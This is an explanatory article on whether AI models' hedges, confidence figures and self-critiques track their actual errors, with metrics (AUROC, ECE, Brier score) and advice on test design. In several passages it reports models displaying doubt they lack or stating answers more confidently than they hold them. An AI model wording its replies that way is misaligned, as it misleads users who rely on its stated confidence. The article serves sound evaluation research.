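# Does an AI model's requested self-doubt track its errors?

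## Displayed doubt and calibrated doubt

Requested self-doubt is any hedge, confidence figure, self-critique or list of possible errors that an AI model gives because someone asked for it. People ask for it hoping to catch mistakes, and they treat reservations as a reason to check an answer and a lack of them as a sign that it is safer. This is sound only if the model expresses more doubt when it is more likely to be wrong, which can't be determined from a single reply.

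Suppose a user asks a chat assistant when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened, and the assistant correctly answers 1932. The user then asks, "could you be wrong?" The assistant says it could be, because people sometimes confuse the opening with 1930, when the two halves of the arch met. It adds that sources may disagree, that language models make mistakes with dates, and that it has not looked anything up. These are sensible reasons for doubt, but the assistant would probably have given much the same list if it had answered 1930, and the remark about the arch would then have explained a real error. A reader who sees only the list cannot tell whether the answer was right. *Could you be wrong* (Hills, 2025) includes real exchanges of this kind with ChatGPT, but they start from answers with a known fault, so they don't show how the question affects a sound answer.

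A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. A chat assistant is a language model set up to continue a dialogue by writing the assistant's part. In a later stage of training, people compare pairs of replies, and a second program, called a reward model, learns to score replies as those people would. Training then shifts the assistant's replies, including their tone, toward whatever scores well.

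Reward models tend to favor a plain, direct tone. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers. All five preferred wrong answers without the hedge to wrong answers with it. When the correct answer carried the hedge, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. This preference seems to come partly from people. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that human raters marked down hedged wording, though they did not similarly favor emphatic wording. An assistant therefore tends to sound sure by default and unsure when a user asks it to. Both tones reflect what people want from the text, and neither can be treated as a measure of the evidence until it has been tested as one.

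### Four kinds of uncertainty

Displayed uncertainty is how unsure a text sounds, regardless of how likely it is to be wrong. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews linguistic research showing that, besides expressing doubt, people also hedge to be polite, especially toward someone of higher status, and to limit the blame if they turn out to be wrong. Models' hedging also varies with the social setting. Ulmer and colleagues asked six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions under various invented relationships. Models playing a citizen addressing a monarch almost always expressed uncertainty, but they did so far less uniformly in a neutral setting.

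Uncertainty is calibrated when stated confidence matches how often answers given with that confidence are right. If an assistant says it is "70% sure" of each of a hundred answers, about seventy of them should be correct. Calibration is a property of a set of answers and does not apply to a single answer.

Intrinsic confidence is how firmly the model holds an answer, whether or not the answer is true. The reply does not show it, so researchers estimate it, most often by asking the question again. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, sampled twenty further answers to each question and used the share that did not contradict the original as their estimate. If five of the twenty gave a different year for the bridge, the estimated confidence in 1932 would be 75%. Other researchers use the probabilities that the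 model assigns to possible next words, or train a small classifier (a probe) on the model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it works.

Faithful calibration is agreement between how sure the model sounds and its intrinsic confidence, whether or not the answer is right. It applies to each claim separately. *MetaFaith* (2025) gives the example "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961", which states one claim flatly and hedges the other. The sentence is faithful if the model would repeat the claim about his profession nearly every time but give the year less consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, consider a looser standard. A model's "perhaps" would still be informative if the model always used it at the same level of confidence, even if that level might not match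 what a reader means by the word. They found that the level varied from task to task across thirteen models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Answers can display doubt without being calibrated or faithful, as three hotel employees illustrate. One receptionist starts every answer with "I could be mistaken, but", although she has worked there for twenty years, gives the same bus times whenever anyone asks, and is right. The doubt she displays is neither calibrated nor faithful. Her colleague tells guests flatly that the last bus leaves at 11:40, then writes "70%" next to the answer in a private log. Seven in ten of the entries marked this way turn out to be correct, so the log is calibrated, but guests hear more certainty than he has. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) describes a model in the same position, with well-calibrated figures and every reply worded as plain fact. The night porter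 has memorised last year's timetable. He sounds certain and would give the same answers tomorrow, so his answers are faithful, but most of them are wrong.

No example can show intrinsic confidence alone, because every answer has some. The veteran receptionist and the night porter both have a lot of it, but only the receptionist's guests catch the bus.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue for faithful calibration in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*. A model may be unable to determine whether its answer is true, they argue, but its wording can in principle match its internal state. They think this would already be useful, much as patients trust a doctor who distinguishes a firm diagnosis from a hypothesis. This seems right, but faithful wording helps someone check a particular answer only to the extent that the model's intrinsic confidence is lower on wrong answers.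 Yona and colleagues accept that confident errors would remain.

A model's stated confidence can also differ from its internal confidence. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared several confidence signals on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. The models' internal probabilities were the best calibrated, and their written confidence figures were the worst. A statement of doubt can therefore mislead either because the model's internal confidence is poorly calibrated or because the statement doesn't reflect that confidence.

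### What people ask for

The requests vary endlessly in wording, but most are of five kinds.

- Hedging words. The user wants the phrasing of the answer to carry the doubt. Yona, Aharoni and Geva told models to convey any uncertainty "by precisely hedging this answer".
- A confidence figure, either a percentage or a label that stands for one. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) used a prompt that shows the model its own earlier answer and asks for one of ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", with no explanation.
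- Reasons the answer could be wrong. "Could you be wrong?" usually works as a request of this kind, and so does asking the model to imagine that the answer has turned out to be mistaken and to explain why.
- A check or critique, in which the model goes back over the answer and gives a verdict or points out faults.
- A revision, in which the model produces a new answer. When it has no new outside information to work from, researchers speak of intrinsic self-correction.

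These requests differ in how easily the model can report that nothing is wrong. It can give a confidence figure of 99%, or check its answer and keep it. But a request for reasons the answer might be wrong presupposes that there are some, and a cooperative assistant will find them, because almost any claim about the world has conceivable objections. Since the model will almost always produce a list, any information about whether the answer is wrong would have to come from the content or seriousness of the items.

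Real prompts often combine several kinds of request. One in *Think²* (2026) instructs the model to review its reasoning critically, say whether its answer is correct, and give the correct answer if it is not. A longer version also requests a confidence level. Such combinations may work well, but a good result does not show which part was responsible. This matters because *DoubtBench* (2026) found that an instruction to doubt and an instruction to check have separate effects on accuracy.

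### The central test

Doubt is evidence of error only if it appears more often, or more strongly, when the answer is wrong. This is called discrimination, and researchers usually measure it with AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Suppose an assistant answers a hundred questions, eighty correctly and twenty incorrectly. If it adds caveats to every answer, 20% of the answers with caveats are wrong. This is the same as the overall error rate, so the caveats don't help a reader identify the errors. Now suppose it expresses serious doubt about fifteen of the wrong answers and twenty of the right ones. Fifteen of the thirty-five doubted answers are then wrong (43%), compared with five of the other sixty-five (about 8%). Both the presence and the absence of doubt now help a reader judge how likely an answer is to be wrong, although most of the doubted answers are still correct.

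Good calibration does not guarantee that a model's confidence will help identify its errors. Yona, Geva and Matias give the example of a model that assigns a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores are useless for finding the errors because they are all the same. Hedges are also useless for this if the model hedges every answer to the same degree.

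Testing whether a model's doubt tracks its errors requires a set of questions with known answers, including some that the model answered correctly. Examining one exchange closely is not enough, however specific or humble the model's caveats are. A passing result does not automatically carry over to other models, kinds of request or kinds of question.

### What "performance" means

A reply performs doubt when it is worded as doubtful and would have been worded that way even if the answer had been right or the model had been confident in it. The term describes the text and does not imply any motive, including an intent to deceive.

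We can test whether caveats appear equally often on right and wrong answers without knowing a model's motives, and there are good reasons to leave motive out. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, note that a person may say something false in good faith, to deceive, or from a habit of making things up. They argue that only the last of these applies directly to a chat assistant, which has no beliefs or intentions in the literal sense and is better understood as playing a character. On that account, a user who asks for humility gets what a humble character would say. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* takes a related view of its assistant, Claude, but leaves open whether the later stages of training also give a model goals of its own, beyond those of the character.

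Researchers can measure performance in this sense. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared the reasoning that two large models wrote out with what probes could decode from their activations. Especially on easy recall questions, the probes could decode the final answer long before the written reasoning revealed it. The model was already strongly confident but continued to produce deliberation. However, backtracking occurred almost exclusively in responses where the probes also detected a large shift in belief, so not all visible wavering is performance. That wavering arose while the models were working through problems, though, and doubt produced on request may not behave the same way.

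*Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) analyses only the text of essays. It separates markers that tie a claim to identifiable evidence from "performed hesitancy", which sounds uncertain but lacks that grounding, such as stock remarks about how complex a matter is. Performed hesitancy was about twice as dense in 75 essays by four AI models as in essays by human experts or non-experts. The prompts had told the models to engage honestly with uncertainty. Bakhshi suspects that this instruction lowered the figure, but it might equally have raised it, and the study had no essays written without the instruction for comparison. An AI model annotated the essays, and its annotations were not fully checked against human coders. The study did not examine whether the hedged claims were wrong, so its finding is only about displayed uncertainty.

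### Three possible benefits

Asking a model to doubt itself might produce a warning that a particular answer is wrong, useful extra information, or a better answer. People tend to confuse these outcomes, but each needs its own test.

The comparison of right and wrong answers above tests whether the doubt works as a warning. The extra information it provides needs a different test. For example, it is useful to know that the arch of the bridge closed in 1930, whichever year the assistant gave, because the reader then knows which two dates to keep apart when looking the matter up. To test for this benefit, someone who knows the subject can judge whether the added points are true, relevant and missing from the original answer. Hills's exchanges mainly provide evidence of this kind. In one of them, the follow-up question brought out a scientific controversy that ChatGPT's first reply had left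 out.

Testing whether requested self-doubt improves a model's answers requires comparing them before and after revision, counting both the wrong answers it corrected and the right answers it made wrong. The test also needs a comparison group in which the model simply answers again, since a second attempt may help without any mention of doubt.

Any of these benefits can occur without the others. An assistant might add the same caveats to every answer, which doesn't warn readers about the wrong ones, and still correct some of its errors when it revises. Another might reliably flag the dates it is likely to have wrong but be unable to correct them. A developer who shows that self-critique raises a model's accuracy by several points has therefore not yet shown that readers can use the critiques to identify the wrong answers.

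## Testing whether doubt tracks error

A test of whether doubt tracks error needs questions with known answers and at least two versions of the prompt. Every reply also needs two separate scores, one for whether the answer is right and one for how much doubt the reply expresses.

### The procedure

The questions should resemble those the model will face in use and be hard enough that it gets a fair number wrong. Published question sets are convenient, but a model may have seen the answers in training. *DoubtBench* avoids this by building puzzles from templates. A program picks the hidden facts, computes the answer and only then writes the question, so a wording error cannot change the answer key. The tester should also settle the prompts and scoring rules before reading any replies, because they may be tempted to discard inconvenient replies afterwards.

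Next, the tester asks the same questions with and without the request for doubt. The results are easiest to interpret when both versions start from the same first answer, so the tester makes two copies of the conversation after that answer. In one copy, the tester asks a neutral follow-up, such as "How likely is this answer to be right, from 0 to 100%?" In the other, the tester makes the request for doubt and then asks the same question. Because both figures describe the same answer, a consistent difference between them must come from the request. If the request is part of the original prompt, as with "hedge if you are unsure", the answers themselves may change, so the tester has to mark each version's answers separately.

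A request for doubt can also change how often the model answers. In 2024 tests by Yona and colleagues, models declined about 1% of questions under an ordinary prompt and 10% when the prompt told them to hedge if uncertain. If the declined questions are mostly hard, the remaining answers will make the model look better than it is, so the tester needs to report the share of questions answered.

The next step is to grade each reply for correctness, which should not depend on its tone. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) has a usable rule, in which a language model grades whichever answer the reply commits to. A reply that leans toward the right answer is correct even if it is full of qualifiers, and one that mentions the right answer but leans toward another is incorrect. Replies that refuse to choose get a separate grade.

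That last grade is easy to get wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 142 factual questions, each asked once in full and once with a key detail missing. The two raters agreed on correctness 92.5% of the time, yet both had marked many replies wrong when the model had only asked for the missing detail. The team caught this in a later review of the labels and recoded 247 replies as abstentions. The high agreement showed only that the raters were applying the same rule, which was not the one they had written down.

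The final step is to compare the doubt expressed on right and wrong answers. In the same study, when not asked for doubt, the models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Of the hedged answers, 64.0% were wrong, compared with 40.2% of the unhedged ones. Hedging was therefore some indication of error, though most wrong answers were not hedged. Asking for doubt is worthwhile only if it improves on a baseline like this one.

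### AUROC, ECE and the Brier score

Suppose the model gives answer $i$ a confidence $p_i$ between 0 and 1, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Three measures summarise how confidence relates to correctness.

AUROC compares every right answer with every wrong one. With $n_R$ right answers in the set $R$ and $n_W$ wrong answers in the set $W$,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_R\,n_W}\sum_{i \in R}\sum_{j \in W}\left(\mathbf{1}[p_i > p_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[p_i = p_j]\right)$$

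where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, explain it as a bet. Draw one right and one wrong answer at random, and bet that the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with ties counting as half a win. Only the order of the figures matters, so halving every confidence leaves AUROC unchanged.

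If doubt is recorded only as present or absent, AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the share of wrong answers with doubt and the share of right answers with doubt. The assistant in the previous section expressed serious doubt about fifteen of its twenty wrong answers and twenty of its eighty right ones, so its AUROC would be 0.75. The unprompted hedges that Sadi and colleagues coded on a three-level scale had an AUROC of 0.56.

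Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy, group by group. The tester sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, for example 0–10%, 10–20% and so on, and computes

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $N$ is the total, $\text{acc}(b)$ is the share of the bin's answers that are right, and $\text{conf}(b)$ is their average confidence. An ECE of 0.20 means that confidence misses accuracy by 20 percentage points on average. The result depends partly on the bins. Models like round numbers, which often fall exactly on the edge between two bins, so the tester has to say which bin a figure of 90% belongs to.

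The Brier score needs no bins:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that states 100% on every right answer and 0% on every wrong one scores 0, and a model that always states 50% scores 0.25. Because the differences are squared, a confident error raises the score far more than a hesitant one. The score is a reasonable overall measure because it reflects both calibration and discrimination, but a better score doesn't by itself show which of the two improved.

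### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 70 right, and at first states 90% confidence in every answer. All the answers fall in one bin, so ECE is |0.70 − 0.90| = 0.20. The Brier score is the average of (0.90 − 1)² = 0.01 for each right answer and (0.90 − 0)² = 0.81 for each wrong one, which comes to 0.25. AUROC is 0.5 because every right answer has the same stated confidence as every wrong one.

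The user then asks the model to doubt its answer and give a new confidence figure. Of two hypothetical models that behaved identically up to this point, Model A now states 70% on every answer, while Model B states 85% on the right answers and 35% on the wrong ones.

| | Before the request | Model A, after | Model B, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the 70 right answers | 90% | 70% | 85% |
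| Confidence in the 30 wrong answers | 90% | 70% | 35% |
| Average confidence | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| ECE | 0.20 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.0525 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Model A now has a perfect ECE, since it states 70% and is right 70% of the time. Its figures let the user estimate how many answers are likely to be wrong, but not which ones. If the user has time to check thirty answers, thirty chosen at random will include nine errors on average. With Model B, the user can check the thirty answers at 35% and find all thirty errors.

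Model B's ECE is nevertheless slightly worse than before the request. Its answers at 85% confidence are all right, a gap of 15 points, and its answers at 35% are all wrong, a gap of 35 points. Its ECE is therefore 0.7 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.21. Someone choosing between the two models on ECE alone would pick Model A.

The Brier scores give a sensible ranking of the models here, but Model A's improvement from 0.25 to 0.21 could mislead because it comes entirely from better calibration. When 70% of answers are right, a model that states the same figure every time can score no better than 0.21 (0.7 × 0.3).

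Real results are less stark, but a model can still do well on calibration and poorly on discrimination, or the reverse. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) gives examples from medical questions. One model, Microsoft-Decision-1, separated right from wrong answers fairly well (AUROC 0.811) although it was badly overconfident (ECE 0.331). Another, GPT-6 Luna, had a low ECE of about 0.05 to 0.06. Yet a rule that sent its answers below 90% confidence for review would have flagged 37 answers in Spanish and 45 in English, of which only three and four, respectively, were wrong. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) compared more than ten ways of estimating confidence on 347,496 pieces of model reasoning. The best AUROC (0.672) and the best ECE (0.148) came from different methods.

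### Uniform and differential shifts

Comparing how far confidence falls on right and wrong answers shows whether a request for doubt has added any information. In the worked example, Model A's confidence fell by 20 points on both right and wrong answers, a uniform shift. Model B's fell by 5 points on right answers and 55 on wrong ones, a differential shift. The average fall across all hundred answers is 20 points for both models (for Model B, 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 55), so a study that reported only the average could not distinguish them. The distinction between uniform and differential shifts comes from Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), who applied it to AI coding agents' estimates of whether a task would succeed in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*.

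Anyone with a batch of marked answers can reproduce a uniform shift without asking the model anything. If answers stated at 90% are right 70% of the time, the tester can relabel every later 90% as 70%, which gives exactly Model A's figures. When the original confidence figures vary, a common method is Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from stated confidence to observed accuracy on one batch and applies it to the next.

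Relabelling could not have produced Model B's figures, because every answer started at 90% and a rule based only on the figure would give them all the same new one. It could, however, correct the miscalibration that remains. A trial batch would show that answers at 85% are always right and answers at 35% always wrong, and the tester could change the figures to 100% and 0%. Poor calibration can often be repaired this way, but relabelling cannot make figures separate right answers from wrong ones if they don't already.

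Comparing the falls in confidence on right and wrong answers needs more care when the starting figures already differ. Suppose a model starts at 90% on right answers and 60% on wrong ones, and the request leads it to square those figures, giving 81% and 36%. Confidence has fallen by 9 points on right answers and 24 on wrong ones, which looks like a differential shift. But squaring uses only the old figures, so it adds no information about which answers are wrong, and AUROC is 1 both before and after the request. A uniform shift also shows that the request added nothing, though the original figures may already have been informative. It is therefore best to report both falls together with AUROC before and after the request.

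### Turning tone into a number

Confidence figures can go straight into these formulas, but someone first has to decide how much doubt a hedge, critique or list of reasons expresses.

The easiest way to measure doubt is to count words that express it. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses a list that includes "might", "perhaps" and "unclear", and ignores a match if a word such as "not" comes just before it. Counting is fast and repeatable, but it misses expressions that are not on the list, and this list omits "I think" and "I'm not sure". It also picks up words that express no doubt, such as "could" in "the bridge could carry trams".

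Human raters can take context into account, provided they agree on what they are looking for. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, raters sorted replies into hedged, qualified and assertive. Their agreement beyond chance, measured by kappa, was only 0.498 on the first attempt, where 1 is perfect. After rereading the definitions and scoring the replies again, they reached 1.0. But the definitions were so coarse that a plain statement and one containing "likely" both counted as qualified.

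Researchers now often use a judge model, a language model that scores how confident a text sounds. Yona and colleagues defined the score as the probability a reader would give the claim from the reply alone. The judge gets a few examples that pair hedges with numbers, then scores each claim from 0 to 1. Liu and Cohan compared such scores with a survey of what people take common phrases to mean. Sentences with "probably" had an average score of 0.68, and the survey median was 0.70. For "probably not", the average was 0.33 and the median was 0.25. Judges agreed less closely with human ratings of 800 whole texts. The best judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached a correlation of 0.68, and the newer GPT-5 reached only 0.55.

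A single score also doesn't show how much readers disagree. In the survey, the middle half of estimates for "unlikely" ranged from 10% to 30%. The method Yona and colleagues used covers only explicit hedges, so the score may miss doubt expressed in a reply such as "either 1930 or 1932".

A judge who knows the subject may also let an answer's correctness affect the score for tone. Asked how believable "probably 1930" sounds as the year a bridge opened, the judge may give it a low score because the bridge opened in 1932. The doubt would then seem to track error better than it does. One precaution is to replace the answer with a placeholder before scoring the tone.

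### Estimating intrinsic confidence

A tester can compare a model's doubt on right and wrong answers without knowing its intrinsic confidence. If the doubt does not track error, an estimate of that confidence can show whether the model lacks a usable signal or has one that its wording does not convey.

Repeated sampling needs only the model's replies. With $K$ further replies to the same question, the estimate is

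$$\text{conf}(A) = 1 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[\text{reply } k \text{ contradicts } A]$$

where $A$ is the original answer. Liu and Cohan counted unclear cases as half a contradiction. The model's randomness setting has to be above zero, or the replies will barely vary. Long reasoning needs a modified method, because two attempts at the same problem may not share any steps. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, took the reasoning up to a given step, sampled ten continuations from that point and counted how many were consistent with the step.

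Sampling cannot reveal an error that the model makes every time, such as a common misconception. Koriat (2012), in *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence*, reports something similar in people. Participants matched pairs of opposites from unfamiliar languages with their English translations. They were more confident in the match that most people chose, even when it was wrong. Confidence followed how consistently people favored an answer, so it predicted correctness only when the popular answer was right.

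Token probabilities, the model's probabilities for the next piece of text, can measure how strongly it favored the words of its answer. They can also give a finer reading of a stated confidence figure. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes stopping the model just after it writes "0." and reading the probabilities of the ten digits that could follow. Each digit is counted as the midpoint of its range, so 7 becomes 0.75. If the model gives a 60% chance to 7 and a 40% chance to 9, the estimate is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.83.

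The model assigns these probabilities to strings of text, which may not correspond neatly to claims. It might put nearly all its probability on one year but split it between "1932" and "March 1932". The digit method measures how likely the model is to write a particular figure, which need not match its confidence in the answer. Token probabilities can also be unavailable; the service that Sadi and colleagues used didn't return them, so they had to rely on the text.

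The third source is the model's internal activations. Sarfati and colleagues recorded these while a model reasoned about forecasting questions, combined them across the whole text, and trained a small probe to predict whether the forecast would prove correct, without changing the model. The probe's estimates were much better calibrated than the confidence the model stated. But training a probe requires access to the model's internals and answers already marked right or wrong. The probe may also respond to signs that a question is difficult, which is useful for finding errors but not quite the same as measuring how firmly the model holds its answer.

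These methods measure different things, so they can give different results for the same text, as Gani and colleagues found. Anyone reporting intrinsic confidence should therefore name the method they used.

With scores for tone and intrinsic confidence, a tester can also measure faithful calibration. Yona and colleagues take the gap between the two scores for each claim, average the gaps across the reply and subtract the result from 1. Simply averaging these results over many questions gives a model that always sounds completely certain a score equal to its average intrinsic confidence, so it can score high on easy questions without ever adjusting its tone. To prevent this, they give equal weight to each level of intrinsic confidence from low to high, which lowers an always-certain model's score to about 0.5.

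### Errors that spoil a test

If a test includes only wrong answers, almost any doubt will seem to track error. Model A lowered its confidence on all thirty of its wrong answers, but only the seventy right answers show that it would have done so whether or not it was wrong. People often create such a one-sided sample by accident when they collect a model's known mistakes and ask about each one, "Could you be wrong?"

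Another common error is leaving out the neutral control prompt. Any second question may change a model's confidence, and without a control the tester will attribute the change to the request for doubt. Requests that don't ask for doubt can lower people's confidence too. Koriat describes an experiment in which participants who had to list four reasons in favor of their answer ended up less confident than those who had to list one. A good control therefore matches the request for doubt as closely as possible in length and effort, without asking for doubt.

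A request that mixes doubt with an instruction to check causes a similar confusion. *DoubtBench* separates the two by pairing every puzzle with four prompts: one neutral, one with added doubt, one with an added instruction to check, and one with both. The doubt wording contains no checking verbs, and the checking wording contains no words expressing uncertainty. The important comparison is between the prompt with both additions and the prompt with only the instruction to check, since any difference in results must come from the doubt.

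In *DoubtBench*, when the task also asked for visible reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B reached the length limit before its final answer in 7.6% of replies to the neutral prompt and 14.2% of replies to the doubt prompt. The benchmark scores these replies as incorrect but reports how many there are. Without that count, a tester might mistake the additional unfinished replies for evidence that doubt made the model's answers worse.

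AUROC is unstable when a sample contains few wrong answers. If there are only five, each accounts for a fifth of the score, so a single unusual one can move it by up to 0.2. With thirty, one can move it by at most about 0.03. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* reports AUROC only when there are at least five right and five wrong answers, a sensible minimum that still leaves a lot of room for chance. Even with 100 coding tasks, one AUROC of 0.62 reported by Kaddour and colleagues has a 95% confidence interval from 0.50 to 0.75, so it could be no better than chance. Strong models get few easy questions wrong, which makes it harder to collect enough wrong answers. Asking the same question many times does not solve the problem, because the replies are not independent. Sarfati and colleagues therefore compute their intervals by resampling whole questions, keeping all the replies to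 each question together.

Finally, graders may mark an answer differently when they see its hedges. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added hedges to answers that people had already marked. Given a reference answer, GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of the correct answers in one set without hedges and 73.7% with them. It rejected 82.1% of the incorrect answers without hedges and 88.6% with them. Human graders' accuracy barely changed, from 87.3% without hedges to 87.0% with them. These are older judge models, and the larger ones were generally less affected, but newer judges need the same check before anyone relies on them.

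A bias of this size can create a false result. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 answers right and hedges exactly half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones. The hedges don't track errors, so the true AUROC is 0.5. A grader with GPT-4o's error rates would mark about 45% of the hedged answers and 30% of the plain ones wrong, which gives an apparent AUROC of about 0.58. That is higher than the 0.56 for real hedges in *Wrong with Confidence*. The tester can avoid this by giving the grader only the question, the answer key, and the bare answer extracted from each reply.

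## Judging hedging words

Sadi and colleagues provide a good baseline for how informative a model's hedges are when it isn't asked to hedge, because their prompt asked only for accurate, concise answers. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before scoring any replies. They tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and two of Google's Gemma models.

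The incomplete version of each question left out the detail that identified its subject. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?", so a model had to guess who the chief was to answer it. The models asked for the missing detail or declined to answer about a third of the time. When they did answer, their error rate rose from 39.1% on the full questions to 52.0% on the incomplete ones.

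If hedges marked guesses, they should have become much more common on the incomplete questions. Hedges on wrong answers rose only from 22.3% to 27.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Hedges on right answers doubled, from 8.2% to 16.4%. Lucky guesses deserve hedges too, but five in six still had none. Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions included what the model had assumed or a note that something was missing, either of which would have helped a reader more than "I think".

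### What one hedge is worth

Dividing the overall hedging rate on wrong answers by the rate on right ones gives the likelihood ratio of a hedge:

$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(\text{hedge} \mid \text{wrong})}{P(\text{hedge} \mid \text{right})} = \frac{0.247}{0.111} \approx 2.2$$

To use the ratio of 2.2, a reader starts with the odds that an answer is wrong before looking at its wording. These odds are $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the error rate. Multiplying them by the ratio gives the odds that a hedged answer is wrong. About 44% of all the answers in the study were wrong, or odds of 0.80. Multiplying by the ratio gives odds of 1.77, or a 64% chance of error, which matches the study's own count for hedged answers.

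The models left 75.3% of wrong answers and 88.9% of right answers unhedged, which gives unhedged answers a likelihood ratio of 0.85. This is close to 1, so the absence of a hedge is very weak evidence that an answer is right. The table applies the ratios for hedged and unhedged answers to assistants with different error rates.

| Error rate before reading the wording | If the answer has a hedge | If it has none |
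|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 20% | 9% |
| 20% | 36% | 17% |
| 44% (as in the study) | 64% | 40% |

If an assistant is wrong one time in ten and a hedge doubles the chance of error, four out of five hedged answers are still right. Hedged answers are therefore worth checking first, but the lack of a hedge is a poor reason to skip a check. Someone who checked only the hedged answers in the study would have read about 17% of all answers and found 25% of the errors.

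The ratio of 2.2 is an average. Hedges were 2.7 times as common on wrong answers as on right ones for the full questions, but only 1.7 times as common for the incomplete questions, where a warning is most needed. The models also differed, with Gemma 4 31B leaving 60.8% of its wrong answers unhedged and Nemotron 3 Super leaving 82.5%. Anyone relying on hedges from another model should measure its ratio on a batch of answers marked right or wrong.

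The ratio applies once per reply, even if the reply contains several hedges, because those hedges usually come from the same source, either real uncertainty or a habit of speech. The study also counted such a reply only once. "I think it might be 1932, but I'm not certain" contains three hedges, and applying the ratio three times would wrongly raise a 10% chance of error above 50%.

### Asking for hedges

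Most research on requested hedges tests for faithful calibration, not for whether the hedges reveal errors. Yona and colleagues set the pattern in 2024 with faithful response uncertainty, the score described in the previous section. It is 1 minus the average gap between how sure each claim sounds and the model's intrinsic confidence in it. Suppose a model answers "probably 1932", a judge model rates how sure that sounds at 0.7, and 19 of 20 further answers agree with it. The model's intrinsic confidence is 0.95, which is 0.25 higher than the answer sounded, so the score is 0.75. If the model answers "1932" without a hedge and half the further answers contradict it, the score is 0.5. The measure penalises both needless and missing hedges.

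The team tested five Gemini and GPT models of the time on two sets of factual questions, one with many questions about obscure people and works. With an ordinary prompt, none of the models hedged. Their average scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.57, on a scale where a model that always sounds certain scores 0.5. Telling the models to hedge when uncertain helped a little. The best result was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on the obscure questions, but adding worked examples to the same instruction lowered it to 0.53. The models often hedged answers they would have repeated every time and didn't hedge answers they would have given less consistently.

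Those models are now old, but *MetaFaith* found much the same in 2025 with 16 models and ten datasets. The models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 without a request to hedge, and from 0.50 to 0.62 with whichever of four simple requests worked best on each dataset. Average gains were similar whether the request was for a precise hedge, for "genuine" confidence or for doubt expressed as a human would.

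The team then tried twelve more elaborate strategies on five of the models, including step-by-step instructions, worked examples and a promised reward for honest wording. The best raised a model's average score by up to 0.08, but none worked for all five. A humbler tone did not reliably bring a model's wording closer to its confidence. When one strategy told the models that they were shy and should speak with caution and humility, scores fell for Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-mini, stayed the same for two Llama models and rose for one Qwen model.

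### Metacognitive prompts

Prompts that described the model as self-aware did better than a simple request to hedge. The most successful ones told the model that it had a precise sense of its own confidence and included a list of phrases with probabilities, such as 0.87 for "highly likely" and 0.21 for "unlikely". Across 14 models, average scores rose from a range of 0.39 to 0.60 with the simple request to a range of 0.63 to 0.69.

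Much of the improvement came from the list of phrases, so it may not show that the prompt released self-knowledge the models already had. When the team removed the talk of self-awareness and kept the list, half or more of the improvement remained in each of the four models they tested. Some of the gain may also come from an unusually close match between the list and the judge model that scored the wording. The judge had been given examples with nearly the same values, including 0.689 for a sentence with "probably", which the list put at 0.687. This shared vocabulary would still be useful to a reader who understands the words in the same way.

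The metacognitive prompts lowered average accuracy in only four of the 14 models, by three or four percentage points compared with the simple hedging request. Accuracy held steady or rose in the other ten, by as much as eight points in Qwen2.5-7B. Three graduate students compared 120 pairs of response sets and preferred the ones produced with the metacognitive prompts 83% of the time. They were told to ignore whether the answers were correct, so their preference doesn't measure how well the hedges flagged errors.

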